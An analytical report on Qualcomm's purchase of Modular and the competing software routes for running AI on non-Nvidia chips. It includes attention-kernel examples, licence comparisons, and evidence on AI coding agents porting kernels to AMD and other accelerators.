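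Among chipmakers, d-Matrix, a start-up that designs accelerators for inference, gave the clearest written endorsement. Its chief executive, Sid Sheth, called its partnership with Modular "such a natural fit", but d-Matrix's chips weren't among those Modular said it supported that day. In September Lattner said the software worked with six large hardware makers, presumably Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Amazon, Google and Qualcomm. Sheth was endorsing a plan more than a finished product. A small chipmaker has a strong reason to like that plan, because it can't afford to write its own equivalent of CUDA.

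The alliance programme will let chipmakers make a more formal commitment. Modular named no members in its update of 22 October. AMD and d-Matrix are obvious candidates, but neither had publicly joined by then.

### Microsoft and Mojo for Windows

Mojo runs directly on Linux and macOS, but Windows users have to install WSL, a Microsoft tool that runs Linux programs inside Windows. In August Modular said it was working with Microsoft's Windows team on a native version. Logan Iyer, a Microsoft vice president responsible for the Windows platform, said the company was excited about it. Neither company gave a release date.

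Developers disagree about how much Mojo's lack of a native Windows version matters. Some who write scientific software said that they and their colleagues work on Linux. Others replied that many firms allow only Windows computers, and that CUDA had attracted students partly because they could learn it on a Windows laptop. A native version would do little for data centres, which mostly run AI on Linux, but it could ease Mojo's shortage of experienced programmers.

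The project also suits both companies' laptop businesses. Microsoft wants Windows programs to run well on Snapdragon laptops, and Qualcomm sells the chips inside them. Microsoft's support is therefore good evidence that Mojo will reach Windows, but it doesn't show that Microsoft plans to run MAX in its Azure data centres.

### Analysts

Analysts generally thought Qualcomm was right to buy Modular. In June NAND Research called the price steep but justified, because Qualcomm could make chips other than Nvidia's a low-risk choice if the software "stays credibly open". ABI Research's *Dragonfly Roadmap Plus Modular Acquisition Dominate Investor Day* (2026) argues that software that runs on several makers' chips could make it easier for the largest cloud companies, many of which design their own accelerators, to install Qualcomm's racks alongside them.

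Most of the analysts' doubts concern Qualcomm's neutrality. Holger Mueller, in Constellation Research's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* (2026), thought Modular's ability to stay cross-platform would be key because Qualcomm has its own inference product. Techzine reported that The Register had raised similar questions about Mojo's independence. In August, NAND Research wrote that other chipmakers had not yet had time to test Qualcomm's neutrality, and that Modular had little production experience beyond showcase customers such as MiniMax.

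ABI Research warned that AI developers work almost entirely in Python and may not want to learn Mojo. Those who only run models can avoid Mojo because MAX has a Python interface. The problem is greater for the smaller group who write kernels, and Modular needs them to share the work of supporting new models. ABI Research also advised Qualcomm to submit its chips to independent benchmarks and to offer them through Modular Cloud, so developers could try them without buying any.

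Jon Peddie, who runs a firm that studies the graphics-chip market, writes in *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA* (2026) that the test is whether Qualcomm will pay for enough library and tooling work over the next 18 months. He thinks Nvidia's advantage was never really its compiler. He mentions that Mostafa Hagog, one of Modular's engineering leaders, previously ran the Nvidia teams behind cuDNN and CUTLASS, two of the libraries that make CUDA hard to leave. Peddie's claim that developers can now target all these chips without rewriting the kernel for each one is less convincing, because Modular's engineers had to write new matrix and attention kernels for Qualcomm's older card.

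NAND Research and Peddie also disagree about what Qualcomm gave up by publishing the compiler. NAND Research says Qualcomm surrendered control over intellectual property it had just bought. Peddie thinks Qualcomm gave up nothing, since it was never going to earn much from compiler licences. He has the better argument, because Qualcomm bought Modular knowing that it had already announced its plan to publish the compiler.

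Peddie also asks why Qualcomm didn't hand the software to Khronos, the industry group that manages SYCL and several graphics standards. Khronos members agree on a written standard, and companies then write their own software to follow it, whereas a foundation like Rust's, which monte proposed, supports one shared body of code. Shared code is probably safer for software meant to behave the same on every chip.

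### Who uses Mojo and MAX

Seth (2026), in *Modular / Mojo nightly repo update*, counted 84 new sets of changes in Modular's main repository on 20 October, apparently about a day's work. That was two days before a release, when programmers are often busy. The count shows that Qualcomm hadn't abandoned the project. It doesn't identify who made the changes, but Modular's own staff probably made most of them. Changes from people outside Qualcomm would be better evidence of adoption, especially if engineers at AMD or another chipmaker kept sending them after the publicity had faded.

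The forum's figures suggest a small community. By November, the thread on the sale had 1,116 views and seven replies, according to Modular's list. The main announcement of Mojo 1.0 had 1,224 views, but the FAQ on MAX's new licence had only 195 and no replies. These figures don't measure the number of users, since one person can view a thread several times and many developers talk elsewhere. Still, a chipmaker deciding whether to support MAX would want to see more interest in the licence terms.

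Some developers outside Modular build things with Mojo. Its October community meeting was about EmberJSON, a library for handling a common data format, and the book *Mojo By Example* was updated for version 1.0 within days of the release. Researchers have also used Mojo for scientific programs and robot navigation. These projects show that outsiders can do useful work in the language, but a company choosing software for a bank's chatbot would learn more from another bank's experience. A Hacker News reader who had tried Modular's software but never got beyond toy examples asked in June whether anyone had used Mojo or the company's other software extensively, and nobody had answered four hours later.

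Modular's August announcement includes no count of downloads, developers or paying customers. Its only usage figure is the billions of tokens a minute that Modular serves for MiniMax. Package downloads would be a rough measure of usage even if Modular published them regularly, because automated test systems may install the same software hundreds of times a day.

MiniMax's traffic is strong evidence that MAX can handle a large production service, but it doesn't show that developers are adopting Mojo. Modular Cloud customers can send requests and receive answers without having to write a kernel or know which chip was used. The shared service also accepts requests in OpenAI's format, as many competing services do, so customers can often switch to or from Modular by changing an address and a few settings. In October, Modular's website advertised same-day support for MiniMax's newer M3.1 Flash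 model, which suggests that the two companies were still working together.

Staff departures could be an early sign of trouble, though the executives who must stay until 2030 to keep their shares are unlikely to leave soon. AMD's customers would also lose an engineer's work if Qualcomm moved that engineer from AMD's kernels to Dragonfly's, even though no one had left the company.

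## Other ways to run AI software on any chip

Developers who don't want to depend on Qualcomm have about ten other ways to avoid writing for CUDA, most of them open source. These options differ mainly in the software layer at which they hide the chip's details. PyTorch, JAX and the vLLM server hide them from people who build or run models. Triton and TileLang hide some of them from people who write kernels, and SYCL does the same for C++ programmers in general. HIP, SCALE and ZLUDA start from existing CUDA code.

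Attention is a good operation for comparing them, because it is hard to write well and model designers keep changing it. For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and its own, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values:

```
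attention = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V
```

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query. Softmax turns scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results.

A programmer can write this in a line or two of PyTorch, but the obvious method is slow. A model runs the calculation many times in parallel, and each run is called an attention head. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, each head produces a table of about 16.8 million scores. With 32 heads and two bytes per score, one layer's tables take up more than a gigabyte, and the chip has to write them to main memory and read them back.

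Fast kernels avoid this by working through the scores in small tiles and keeping a running total. Suppose the first tile contains a single score of 2. The kernel records 2 as the maximum and e^(2−2), or 1, as the total. If the next tile contains a score of 4, the kernel multiplies the old total by e^(2−4), about 0.135, and adds 1. The result, 1.135, is the same as if the kernel had processed both scores at once, so the kernel never needs the full table.

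FlashAttention, the best-known library of attention kernels, has more than 70,000 lines of code, mostly CUDA, according to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025). Every alternative to CUDA needs some replacement for FlashAttention.

### Frameworks and servers that choose a kernel

PyTorch relies on specialists to write the kernels for hard operations such as attention. It has a single attention function, which passes the work to a kernel that suits the installed chip. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, handles the simpler operations around attention. It records the model's operations as a graph, merges neighbouring ones and generates new kernels for them, usually in Triton on GPUs.

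By some accounts, developers build more than 85 per cent of AI applications with PyTorch (Wheatley, 2026, *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold*). PyTorch has a permissive BSD-style licence, and the foundation that Meta set up in 2022 controls it. PyTorch (2025) listed Qualcomm among the new arrivals after that year's conference.

JAX, Google's framework, relies more on its compiler. It records a Python function as a graph and passes the graph to OpenXLA, an open-source compiler project that Google leads. OpenXLA translates the graph through a common format called StableHLO into code for TPUs, GPUs or ordinary processors. JAX and OpenXLA both use the Apache 2.0 licence. A compiler can produce a correct attention kernel from the formula above, but Google writes its fastest versions by hand in a kernel language called Pallas.

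vLLM works one layer higher, as a server. It leaves most layers of a model to torch.compile and sends attention to one of several interchangeable kernels. On Nvidia's GPUs these include FlashAttention and FlashInfer, and on AMD's the default is a kernel written in Triton. Ringlein and colleagues also list Google's TPUs, Amazon's Inferentia and IBM's Spyre among the chips that vLLM can use. It has an Apache 2.0 licence and belongs to the same foundation as PyTorch, according to PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Conference North America 2026*.

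The imaginary insurance firm probably wouldn't have to translate the CUDA kernels that compress its conversation records if it used vLLM. vLLM can store these records in an 8-bit format on several makers' chips, so the firm might be able to delete the kernels. It would still have to check that the model's answers were as good as before.

Choosing a kernel for each chip works only if someone has written a kernel for that chip. When vLLM's developers redesigned their server as V1, they grouped users' requests in a new way that only the CUDA version of FlashAttention supported, so V1 ran only on Nvidia's GPUs at first, according to PyTorch's *Enabling vLLM V1 on AMD GPUs with Triton*. vLLM's older AMD kernels, written in C++ and HIP, were hard to adapt, so engineers from AMD, IBM and Red Hat wrote the Triton kernel that is now the default.

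### PyTorch on Google's TPUs

Google took three attempts to make PyTorch work well on its TPUs. With the 2020 version, PyTorch/XLA, developers had to mark which parts of their code to compile, then wait a long time for it to compile. It also couldn't run operations one at a time, which is how most people debug a PyTorch model. A later tool, TorchAX, ran PyTorch models through JAX. In mid-2025 Google started again with Meta's PyTorch team, and on 20 October 2026 they released TorchTPU as open source. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) says the earlier tools "shoehorned" PyTorch into JAX's way of working.

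Moving a model to a TPU should now take little more than changing "cuda" to "tpu" in its code. The team tested this on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Simpson warns that this change alone won't give peak speed, because a model's design may suit a GPU better.

*TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that many models use attention heads of length 64, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at 128 or 256. Someone designing a new model can easily choose 128, but the insurance firm uses a finished model and would have to retrain it to change the length.

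Running attention on the TPU takes several steps. PyTorch records the model, TorchTPU translates the recording into StableHLO, and OpenXLA compiles that into machine code. For the most computationally demanding operations, the compiled model calls kernels written in Pallas, according to Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU*. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes that the kernel layer remains specific to the TPU. So developers keep their model's code, and Google's specialists rewrite the kernels, much as Modular's engineers did for Qualcomm's card.

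Google reports that TorchTPU used up to 52 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed when training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). TorchTPU compiles through OpenXLA, so the figure also reflects that compiler's performance. It is respectable, since no training run comes close to 100 per cent. But it compares the software with the chip's theoretical limit, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the same model would train faster in JAX or on an Nvidia GPU at the same price.

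Amazon released a similar tool for its Trainium chips, TorchNeuron, one day before Google. *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it is open source and in public beta. Wheatley reports that Amazon also contributed code to PyTorch that makes several important features independent of Nvidia's GPUs. That contribution may matter more to a small chipmaker such as d-Matrix, which can't use a TPU backend but benefits from any part of PyTorch that no longer depends on an Nvidia chip.

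### Triton

OpenAI leads Triton and publishes it under the permissive MIT licence. Programmers write Python-like instructions for a whole tile of numbers instead of a single thread. The compiler then assigns the numbers to threads and schedules the movement of data into fast memory. These details differ most between GPUs, so leaving them to the compiler means the same source can run on several makers' chips.

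Ringlein and colleagues at IBM used this to write the attention kernel for vLLM. It runs on Nvidia's, AMD's and Intel's GPUs and has roughly 800 lines of code, according to the vLLM project. They tested it by running Llama 3.1 8B for a single user, with a 500-token prompt and answers of up to 12,800 tokens. On Nvidia's H100, their first version reached 19.7 per cent of the speed of FlashAttention 3, the version of the library tuned for that chip. The final version reached 98.6 to 105.9 per cent.

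This is probably the best evidence that portable attention can be fast, but the test was easy for the final kernel. The chip reads 16 gigabytes of weights for every token. The conversation record grows by 131 kilobytes per token and reaches only about 1.7 gigabytes by the end of the longest answer. If time is roughly proportional to the data read, an attention kernel 20 per cent slower than FlashAttention would have slowed the whole model by only about 2 per cent. With many users and long conversations, the chip would spend much more of its time on attention, so a slower kernel would be easier to detect.

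Ringlein and colleagues found no competitive kernel for AMD's MI300, so they could only compare their own versions with each other. The last version was 5.9 times as fast as the first.

The shared source also contains settings for particular chips. The team tried many tile sizes on each GPU and wrote the best ones into the kernel as a few simple rules, some of which check whether the chip is Nvidia's or AMD's. On the H100, this made processing some short prompts up to 9.8 times as fast. In early experiments, settings available only on one maker's chips improved some kernels by up to a further 80 per cent. Triton therefore makes supporting a second GPU much less work, though the kernel still has to be tuned for it.

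AMD's specialists also still write their own kernels. vLLM's *Beyond Porting* describes one AMD option that generates tokens with a HIP kernel. That kernel accepts only certain head sizes, so a model such as Qwen3-235B falls back on a Triton kernel and runs significantly slower. vLLM also offers attention kernels from AMD's own library, AITER, which is partly written in assembly language, the closest a programmer can get to the chip's own instructions.

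### TileLang

Some kernel writers find that Triton hides too much. *TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying by compressed weights, where an expert may want to choose how the numbers are arranged in memory. Like Triton, the TileLang language works on tiles, but it lets programmers choose which memory holds each tile, how the threads share the work and how far ahead to fetch data. They can leave these choices to the compiler until they need more speed.

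TileLang began at Peking University, with help from Microsoft Research and Imperial College London, and has an MIT licence. It is built on TVM, the compiler whose creators founded OctoAI, and produces CUDA code for Nvidia's GPUs and HIP code for AMD's. It added early support for Huawei's Ascend chips and Apple's GPUs in 2025, according to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. By June 2026 it could also compile kernels for CPUs.

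A later conference paper, also called *TileLang*, reports kernels up to five times as fast as Triton's on the H100 and up to six times as fast on AMD's GPUs, with many forms of attention taking fewer than 80 lines of code. These are the best cases, and they depend on how well the Triton version was written. IBM's first and last Triton kernels, for example, also differed in speed about fivefold on the H100. The project also claims that TileLang matched AITER's hand-written assembly on AMD's MI300X for one compressed form of attention, which is a more useful comparison because the reference is stronger.

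AMD encourages developers to use TileLang. *Quickly Developing Powerful Flash Attention Using TileLang on AMD Instinct MI300X GPU* (Huang and Wang, 2026), a tutorial published on AMD's site in January, is meant for developers who don't know HIP well. For matrix multiplication, however, TileLang calls Nvidia's CUTLASS library on Nvidia chips and hand-written HIP code on AMD chips. A new chipmaker would have to supply its own matrix multiplication code before an 80-line TileLang attention kernel could run at a useful speed on its chips.

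### Nvidia's CUDA Tile

Nvidia released its own tile programming system, CUDA Tile, with CUDA 13.1 and called it one of the most fundamental additions since CUDA's invention. A programmer writes an attention kernel as operations on tiles, in a Python language called cuTile. A compiler turns the kernel into Tile IR, a set of instructions for an imaginary tile-based chip, and Nvidia's software translates those instructions for the real GPU. Nvidia says the design "targets portability for NVIDIA Tensor Cores", the matrix units in its GPUs.

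The portability is only between generations of Nvidia's chips, and version 13.2 did not cover all of them. It supported Ampere, Ada and Blackwell, according to the online reference *CUDA Tile IR*, but not Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

On balance, CUDA Tile probably deepens lock-in, because it makes staying with Nvidia cheaper. In a hypothetical case, a firm would have to spend $300,000 to rewrite its kernels for either Nvidia's next generation or AMD's chips, so the rewriting cost wouldn't favor either one. If CUDA Tile cut the cost for Nvidia's next generation to $50,000, moving to AMD would cost $250,000 more than staying, even though AMD's chips would be no harder to program than before.

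Two things limit this effect. A kernel written in tiles is closer to Triton or TileLang than old CUDA code is, so it should be easier to translate later. Nvidia is also connecting Triton to Tile IR, as its *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes, so a developer can keep a kernel in Triton, use Nvidia's newest compiler on Nvidia's chips, and still run the same source on AMD's. A firm that wants to be able to switch chips is therefore better off writing in Triton than directly in cuTile.

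### SYCL

SYCL, a standard managed by Khronos, is an older approach that covers much more than AI. A programmer writes ordinary C++ and marks the parts that should run on an accelerator, and a compiler produces code for each maker's chips. Intel's open-source compiler, DPC++, has the same licence as Mojo and still works with Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, though Intel no longer supplies ready-made adapters for them.

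The Unified Acceleration (UXL) Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, maintains libraries that work with SYCL, including one for neural networks. Its founders in 2023 included Arm, Google Cloud, Intel, Samsung and Qualcomm. Qualcomm was backing an open alternative to CUDA three years before it bought Modular, which makes another.

SYCL can be fast. In 2023 researchers moved a cosmology program, CRK-HACC, from CUDA to SYCL, and it scored 0.96 on Pennycook's measure across AMD's, Intel's and Nvidia's GPUs, partly because they used separate versions of some kernels. Attention is harder because it depends on matrix units, which SYCL 2020, the main version of the standard, doesn't cover. Intel's compiler adds commands for these units as an extension, but an attention kernel that uses those commands may not work with another SYCL compiler. Most AI developers also work in Python and would have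 to learn C++ to use SYCL. SYCL therefore suits laboratories with large scientific programs better than companies that serve language models.

### Starting from CUDA code

AMD's HIP is so similar to CUDA that a tool called hipify can convert much of a CUDA program to HIP by replacing names. HIP code compiles for AMD's GPUs and can also compile for Nvidia's. AMD controls HIP and publishes it under the MIT licence.

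The conversion works well for simple kernels and less well for attention. Threads run in groups of 32 on Nvidia's GPUs and 64 on AMD's data-centre GPUs, so a kernel that adds up scores within a group of 32 may waste half of AMD's threads or give a wrong answer. FlashAttention 3 also uses a Hopper unit that copies tiles in the background, and the MI300 has no equivalent. AMD therefore has a separate copy of the FlashAttention library, which its engineers converted with hipify and then optimised by hand. Ringlein and colleagues complain of having to write tens of thousands of lines of code to port an operation that fits on one line.

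SCALE, a compiler from the British company Spectral Compute, compiles CUDA source code for AMD's GPUs without first converting it to HIP, and provides its own substitutes for Nvidia's libraries. A firm using SCALE only has to maintain the CUDA version of its code. But SCALE is proprietary, so the firm would be relying on a small company to keep up with both Nvidia's language and AMD's chips.

ZLUDA can run CUDA programs on AMD GPUs without their source code. CUDA programs usually contain PTX, an intermediate set of instructions that Nvidia's driver translates for the installed GPU. ZLUDA takes the driver's place and translates the PTX for an AMD GPU. This could help a firm that has lost an old program's source code or bought the program without it. ZLUDA fails if the program contains only Nvidia machine code or calls a library that ZLUDA hasn't replaced.

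ZLUDA's history suggests that it is risky to depend on. AMD funded its main author, Andrzej Janik, until it withdrew, and he published the code in February 2024. AMD objected that summer, so he took the code down and rebuilt ZLUDA from an older version with another backer. Anyone may now use it under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Nvidia's terms are a further risk, because in 2024 its CUDA licence forbade reverse engineering the output of its tools to run that output on other makers' chips.

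SCALE and ZLUDA both keep the original kernel's design. If its author chose tiles to fit the H100's memory, the translated kernel uses the same tiles on an AMD chip with a different memory size. These tools can quickly give a firm a working program and a first idea of its speed on AMD chips, but the firm's programmers still write CUDA, so the firm can easily return to Nvidia.

### The routes compared

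| Route | Where it hides the chip | Main chips | Who controls it | Licence | What a new chip needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch with torch.compile | Framework | Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple GPUs, TPU, Trainium, CPUs | PyTorch Foundation; Google and Amazon for their own backends | BSD type; backends vary | A PyTorch backend and heavy kernels |
| JAX with OpenXLA | Framework and compiler | TPU, Nvidia and AMD GPUs, CPUs | Google leads | Apache 2.0 | A compiler backend and heavy kernels |
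| vLLM | Server | Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs, TPU, several others | PyTorch Foundation | Apache 2.0 | Attention kernels, usually on top of a PyTorch backend |
| Triton | Kernel language | Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs | OpenAI leads | MIT | A compiler backend and new tuning |
| TileLang | Kernel language | Nvidia, AMD and Apple GPUs, Huawei Ascend, CPUs | Its research team | MIT | A code generator, matrix routines and new tuning |
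| CUDA Tile | Kernel language | Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia | Partly open, inside proprietary CUDA | Only Nvidia adds chips |
| SYCL | C++ standard | Intel, Nvidia and AMD GPUs, CPUs | Khronos; UXL for libraries | Open standard; DPC++ is Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions | A compiler backend, matrix code and new tuning |
| HIP | CUDA-like language | AMD and Nvidia GPUs | AMD | MIT | A compiler, libraries and revised kernels |
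| SCALE | Compiler for CUDA source | AMD GPUs | Spectral Compute | Proprietary | Only Spectral Compute adds chips |
| ZLUDA | Replacement for Nvidia's driver | AMD GPUs | Its developers | Apache 2.0 or MIT | A new translator and substitute libraries |
| Modular | All layers from kernel language to server | Nvidia, AMD and Apple GPUs, CPUs; others at an early stage | Qualcomm | Mojo: Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions; MAX core: source-available | A backend and heavy kernels |

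Modular covers more layers than any other route, but a new chip still needs compute-heavy kernels written for it, as it does with PyTorch, JAX and vLLM. These routes also overlap more than the table shows. A firm running vLLM on an AMD GPU uses PyTorch for the model, torch.compile for the simple layers, Triton for attention, and AMD's HIP software underneath.

### The case for a single stack

Modular argues that this mixture is the problem. Different organisations wrote the parts at different times, so optimisations stop at the boundaries between them, and a change in one part can break another. A single stack, in which one team designs the language, compiler, kernels and server together, should be faster and easier to move to other chips.

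IBM's work on attention gives an example of speed lost between parts of the software. Each time vLLM starts a Triton kernel, Triton's own software adds 100 to 300 microseconds of checks. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so vLLM starts attention kernels at least 32 times per token. At 200 microseconds each, the checks add at least 6.4 milliseconds per token, while a chip with 3.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth can read all the model's weights in 5 milliseconds.

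GPU software can avoid these checks by recording a series of kernel launches once and replaying it. But a recording fixes the number of copies of the kernel that start, and IBM's kernel changed this number to suit each conversation. Ringlein and colleagues had to redesign the kernel to keep the number constant, which roughly halved the time the whole model took on the MI300. The design choices in Triton and vLLM were each sensible, but the combination was slow until somebody who understood both systems fixed it.

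Google's three attempts to connect PyTorch to the TPU are stronger evidence for Modular's argument. Few companies have more compiler engineers, yet Google still took six years to get from PyTorch/XLA to TorchTPU. vLLM's redesign, which left AMD's users waiting for a new kernel, also fits the argument.

A single stack doesn't remove these difficulties. Modular also had to write new attention kernels for Qualcomm's card, and one component of its server worked only with Nvidia's GPUs until August. Having one team in charge makes such faults easier to find and fix, but users have to wait for that team. When vLLM didn't work on AMD's GPUs, AMD, IBM and Red Hat could write the missing kernel themselves and add it to the official version.

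PyTorch's supporters also want a common layer, but only at the top. *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a set of slides by engineers from Meta and Google, calls PyTorch "the natural unifying layer", where developers write a model once and run it on the best chip for the job. Below that layer, specialists can use whatever language suits each chip. Custom kernels are the weak point of this approach. A researcher who writes a new form of attention in Triton can run it on three makers' GPUs, but it won't automatically run on a TPU, even if the rest of the model does. PyTorch's team is working on this with Helion, a higher-level language than Triton that can also produce kernels for TPUs. vLLM's developers have tried Helion for attention, but so far only as an experiment.

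### Which users each argument fits

PyTorch and vLLM are probably enough for the insurance firm, because it runs a popular model for which specialists at AMD, Google and elsewhere have already written the kernels. MAX might still be faster. If its 15 per cent advantage over vLLM on Gemma 4 also held for the firm's model and chips, the firm could do the same work with about 13 per cent fewer chips and save $26,000 of its $200,000 monthly bill. If switching cost $200,000 in engineering and testing (an invented figure), the savings would cover it in about eight months. The firm can already change chips without MAX, so speed would be the reason to consider switching.

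Modular's argument is stronger when the standard kernels don't cover what a model needs, as with the new form of attention in MiniMax's M3. A company in that position has to write kernels for every chip it wants to use, and it benefits from a language and server designed to work together. If its engineers understood all the parts, it could instead use Triton or TileLang and connect the kernels to vLLM, as IBM did. Mojo supports some chips that Triton mostly doesn't, such as Apple's GPUs and Qualcomm's accelerators, but Triton has more users and doesn't belong to a chipmaker.

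A small chipmaker probably has the most to gain from a single stack. To offer customers a good version of vLLM, it needs a PyTorch backend, attention kernels and a library for passing data between chips, and it must keep them all working as the projects that use them change. Google had Meta's help with TorchTPU and still needed more than a year. HTEC's port of Modular's software to the TPU took only a few months, though Modular hasn't published the port's speed. But most of the chipmaker's customers already use PyTorch and vLLM, so it may have to support those as well, and Modular would then add to its work.

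The largest cloud companies don't need either argument because they can pay a software team for each chip. Google and Amazon have just shown that they would rather bring PyTorch to their own accelerators than ask customers to adopt something new. Qualcomm seems to be pursuing both approaches, since it is keeping its existing software, built on open tools, alongside Modular's. If most AI200 customers choose PyTorch and vLLM, Qualcomm could sell its accelerators without many people using MAX.

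## Whether AI-written code makes a portable layer unnecessary

Modular, PyTorch, Triton and the other alternatives to CUDA save people from rewriting the same kernels for each chip. A company might not need any of them if a coding agent, an AI model that can run programs, read the results and try again, could write those kernels in an afternoon. Jeremy Nixon, who founded the start-up Infinity, told Business Insider that his company had used such agents to build CUDA-like software for d-Matrix's chips in 10 hours, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026). He thinks this shows Nvidia's main defence is failing.

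Written out, the argument is:

1. AI agents can translate kernels for a new chip and tune them.
2. The cost of having them do so is falling.
3. Lock-in consists largely of that cost.
4. A portable layer therefore loses most of its value, and CUDA loses much of its advantage.

If coding agents made it cheap to switch from Nvidia without a portable layer, Qualcomm's accelerators would be easier to sell, but the company would have paid $3.1 billion for software its customers no longer needed.

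### Anthropic's and Meta's ports to AMD

In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had gotten one of the company's models running on AMD's MI355X chip in about three days. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that the same work used to take up to 12 months. Claude wrote or translated nearly all the kernels with little human help.

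The comparison probably exaggerates the gain. 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) points out that a footnote in Anthropic's slides limits the result to one model and to reading prompts. The older figure of 6 to 12 months seems to cover bringing a whole new kind of chip into use. If reading prompts were a fifth of that work (an invented share), the fair comparison would be three days against five to ten weeks. That would still be a very large saving, and reading prompts depends on matrix multiplication and attention, which are among the hardest kernels to write. But Anthropic described the speed only as usable and gave no figure comparing it with expert code.

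Anthropic also had reasons to publicise the result. It was preparing to sell shares, it sells Claude to programmers, and AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in the company. But Anthropic has agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next generation of GPUs, which would be a very expensive mistake if the software didn't work. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said that before the company committed, one engineer had connected a rack of MI355X chips to Claude and told it to get the machine running, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*.

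*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), by engineers from Meta and AMD, describes moving the training of Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X. AMD's conversion tool first translated the CUDA code. Agents then used the compiler's error messages to fix the result until it compiled, and wrote substitutes for some CUDA libraries that AMD lacked. Zhang and colleagues say that agents have "fundamentally lowered the cost of switching from NVIDIA to AMD".

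The direct port was not fast enough, and the finished version trained some models up to 1.5 times as fast. Agents helped by speeding up individual kernels by 1.6 to 2 times. People also redesigned the models to use the AMD chip's larger memory, which made training 20 per cent faster, and wrote a formula that picks tile sizes without trial runs. The MI350X ended up at 101 per cent of the B200's average speed. But Meta limits its B200s to 750 watts and lets the MI350X use 1,000, so the result is better evidence of how the chips compare in Meta's data centres than of how they compare in general.

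Both companies have thousands of accelerators and employ engineers who can tell a good port from a bad one. Their results support the first premise for AMD's GPUs, which are similar to Nvidia's and have a lot of public code written for them.

### Other chips and harder kernels

*KernelGenBench* is a better test of whether agents can do the same on less familiar hardware. It gave each agent a description of an operation and 30 minutes to write a Triton kernel, then ran the kernel on many combinations of sizes and number formats. Claude Code using Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic has since surpassed, performed best overall.

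| Operations and chip | Correct, % | Speed against existing code |
|---|---|---|
| 110 from PyTorch, Nvidia A100 | 92 | 0.86 |
| 50 from vLLM, Nvidia A100 | 68 | 1.02 |
| 50 from cuBLAS, Nvidia A100 | 94 | 0.51 |
| 110 from PyTorch, Iluvatar CoreX | 83 | 0.83 |
| 110 from PyTorch, an unnamed chip | 89 | 0.18 |

The speeds cover only the correct kernels. In the cuBLAS row, the agent got nearly every operation right, but its kernels ran at about half the speed of Nvidia's library. The vLLM row matters most to a company serving language models. Four combinations of agent and model all failed on 13 of the 50 vLLM operations, including some for attention, compressed matrix multiplication and mixture-of-experts models. Modular's engineers had to write these same kinds of kernels for Qualcomm's card.

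Weaker agents also adapted less well to unfamiliar chips. One of them, AutoKernel using GLM-5.0, got 87 per cent of the PyTorch operations right on Nvidia's chip but only 25 per cent on Iluvatar's.

Agents find GPUs easier to program partly because they have so many examples to learn from. *AscendCraft* (2026), a study of Huawei's NPUs, notes that public NPU kernels are far scarcer and that their code must control memory and timing explicitly, so small mistakes are more likely to break the program. Qualcomm's accelerators have the same disadvantages. AMD has tried to address its own, smaller shortage of examples. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) published about 62,000 HIP kernels and 40,000 Triton kernels for training AI models, all tested on AMD's GPUs.

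### What a kernel costs

The second premise is the easiest to accept. *KernelGenBench* used more than 15 billion tokens at a cost of about $20,000, or roughly $1.33 per million. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 used 1.45 million tokens for each correct kernel on the A100, or about $2 at that average price. Opus probably cost more than the average, but even $20 would be far less than three weeks of a specialist's pay.

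Agents used more tokens to produce faster code and to write for unfamiliar hardware. A more specialised agent using the same model reached 97 per cent of the existing code's speed instead of 78 per cent, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens and got slightly fewer kernels right. Claude Code needed between 1.27 and 2.06 times as many tokens on the five chips from other makers as on Nvidia's.

The agents do better largely because they can run their code. Opus 4.6 got 41 per cent of the operations right in a single attempt and 87 per cent when Claude Code let it test and debug. Results from simpler methods go out of date quickly. In *KernelBenchX*, published in May 2026, the best method got only 30.7 per cent of the tasks right. Another method's code compiled for 64.2 per cent of the tasks but was correct for only 10.8 per cent. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so they don't show a trend,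 but a buyer who read only the May results would have underestimated what agents could do by July.

SemiAnalysis provides direct evidence that supporting different chips now takes less engineering work. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) write that a team of two and a half engineers now uses agents to get new models running on several makers' chips on the day of release. They say this would have been impossible three to six months earlier.

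### How a faulty kernel passes its tests

All these figures depend on the tests. A typical test feeds random numbers to the new kernel and to a trusted one, and passes the new kernel if the outputs nearly match. An agent might write a softmax kernel that doesn't subtract the largest score first. It gives the right answer for random scores between 0 and 1. But if a real model produces a score of 100, the kernel calculates e^100, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, and the output becomes invalid. Similarly, a kernel that works in tiles of 64 and ignores any remainder will handle 4,096 numbers correctly but not 4,100.

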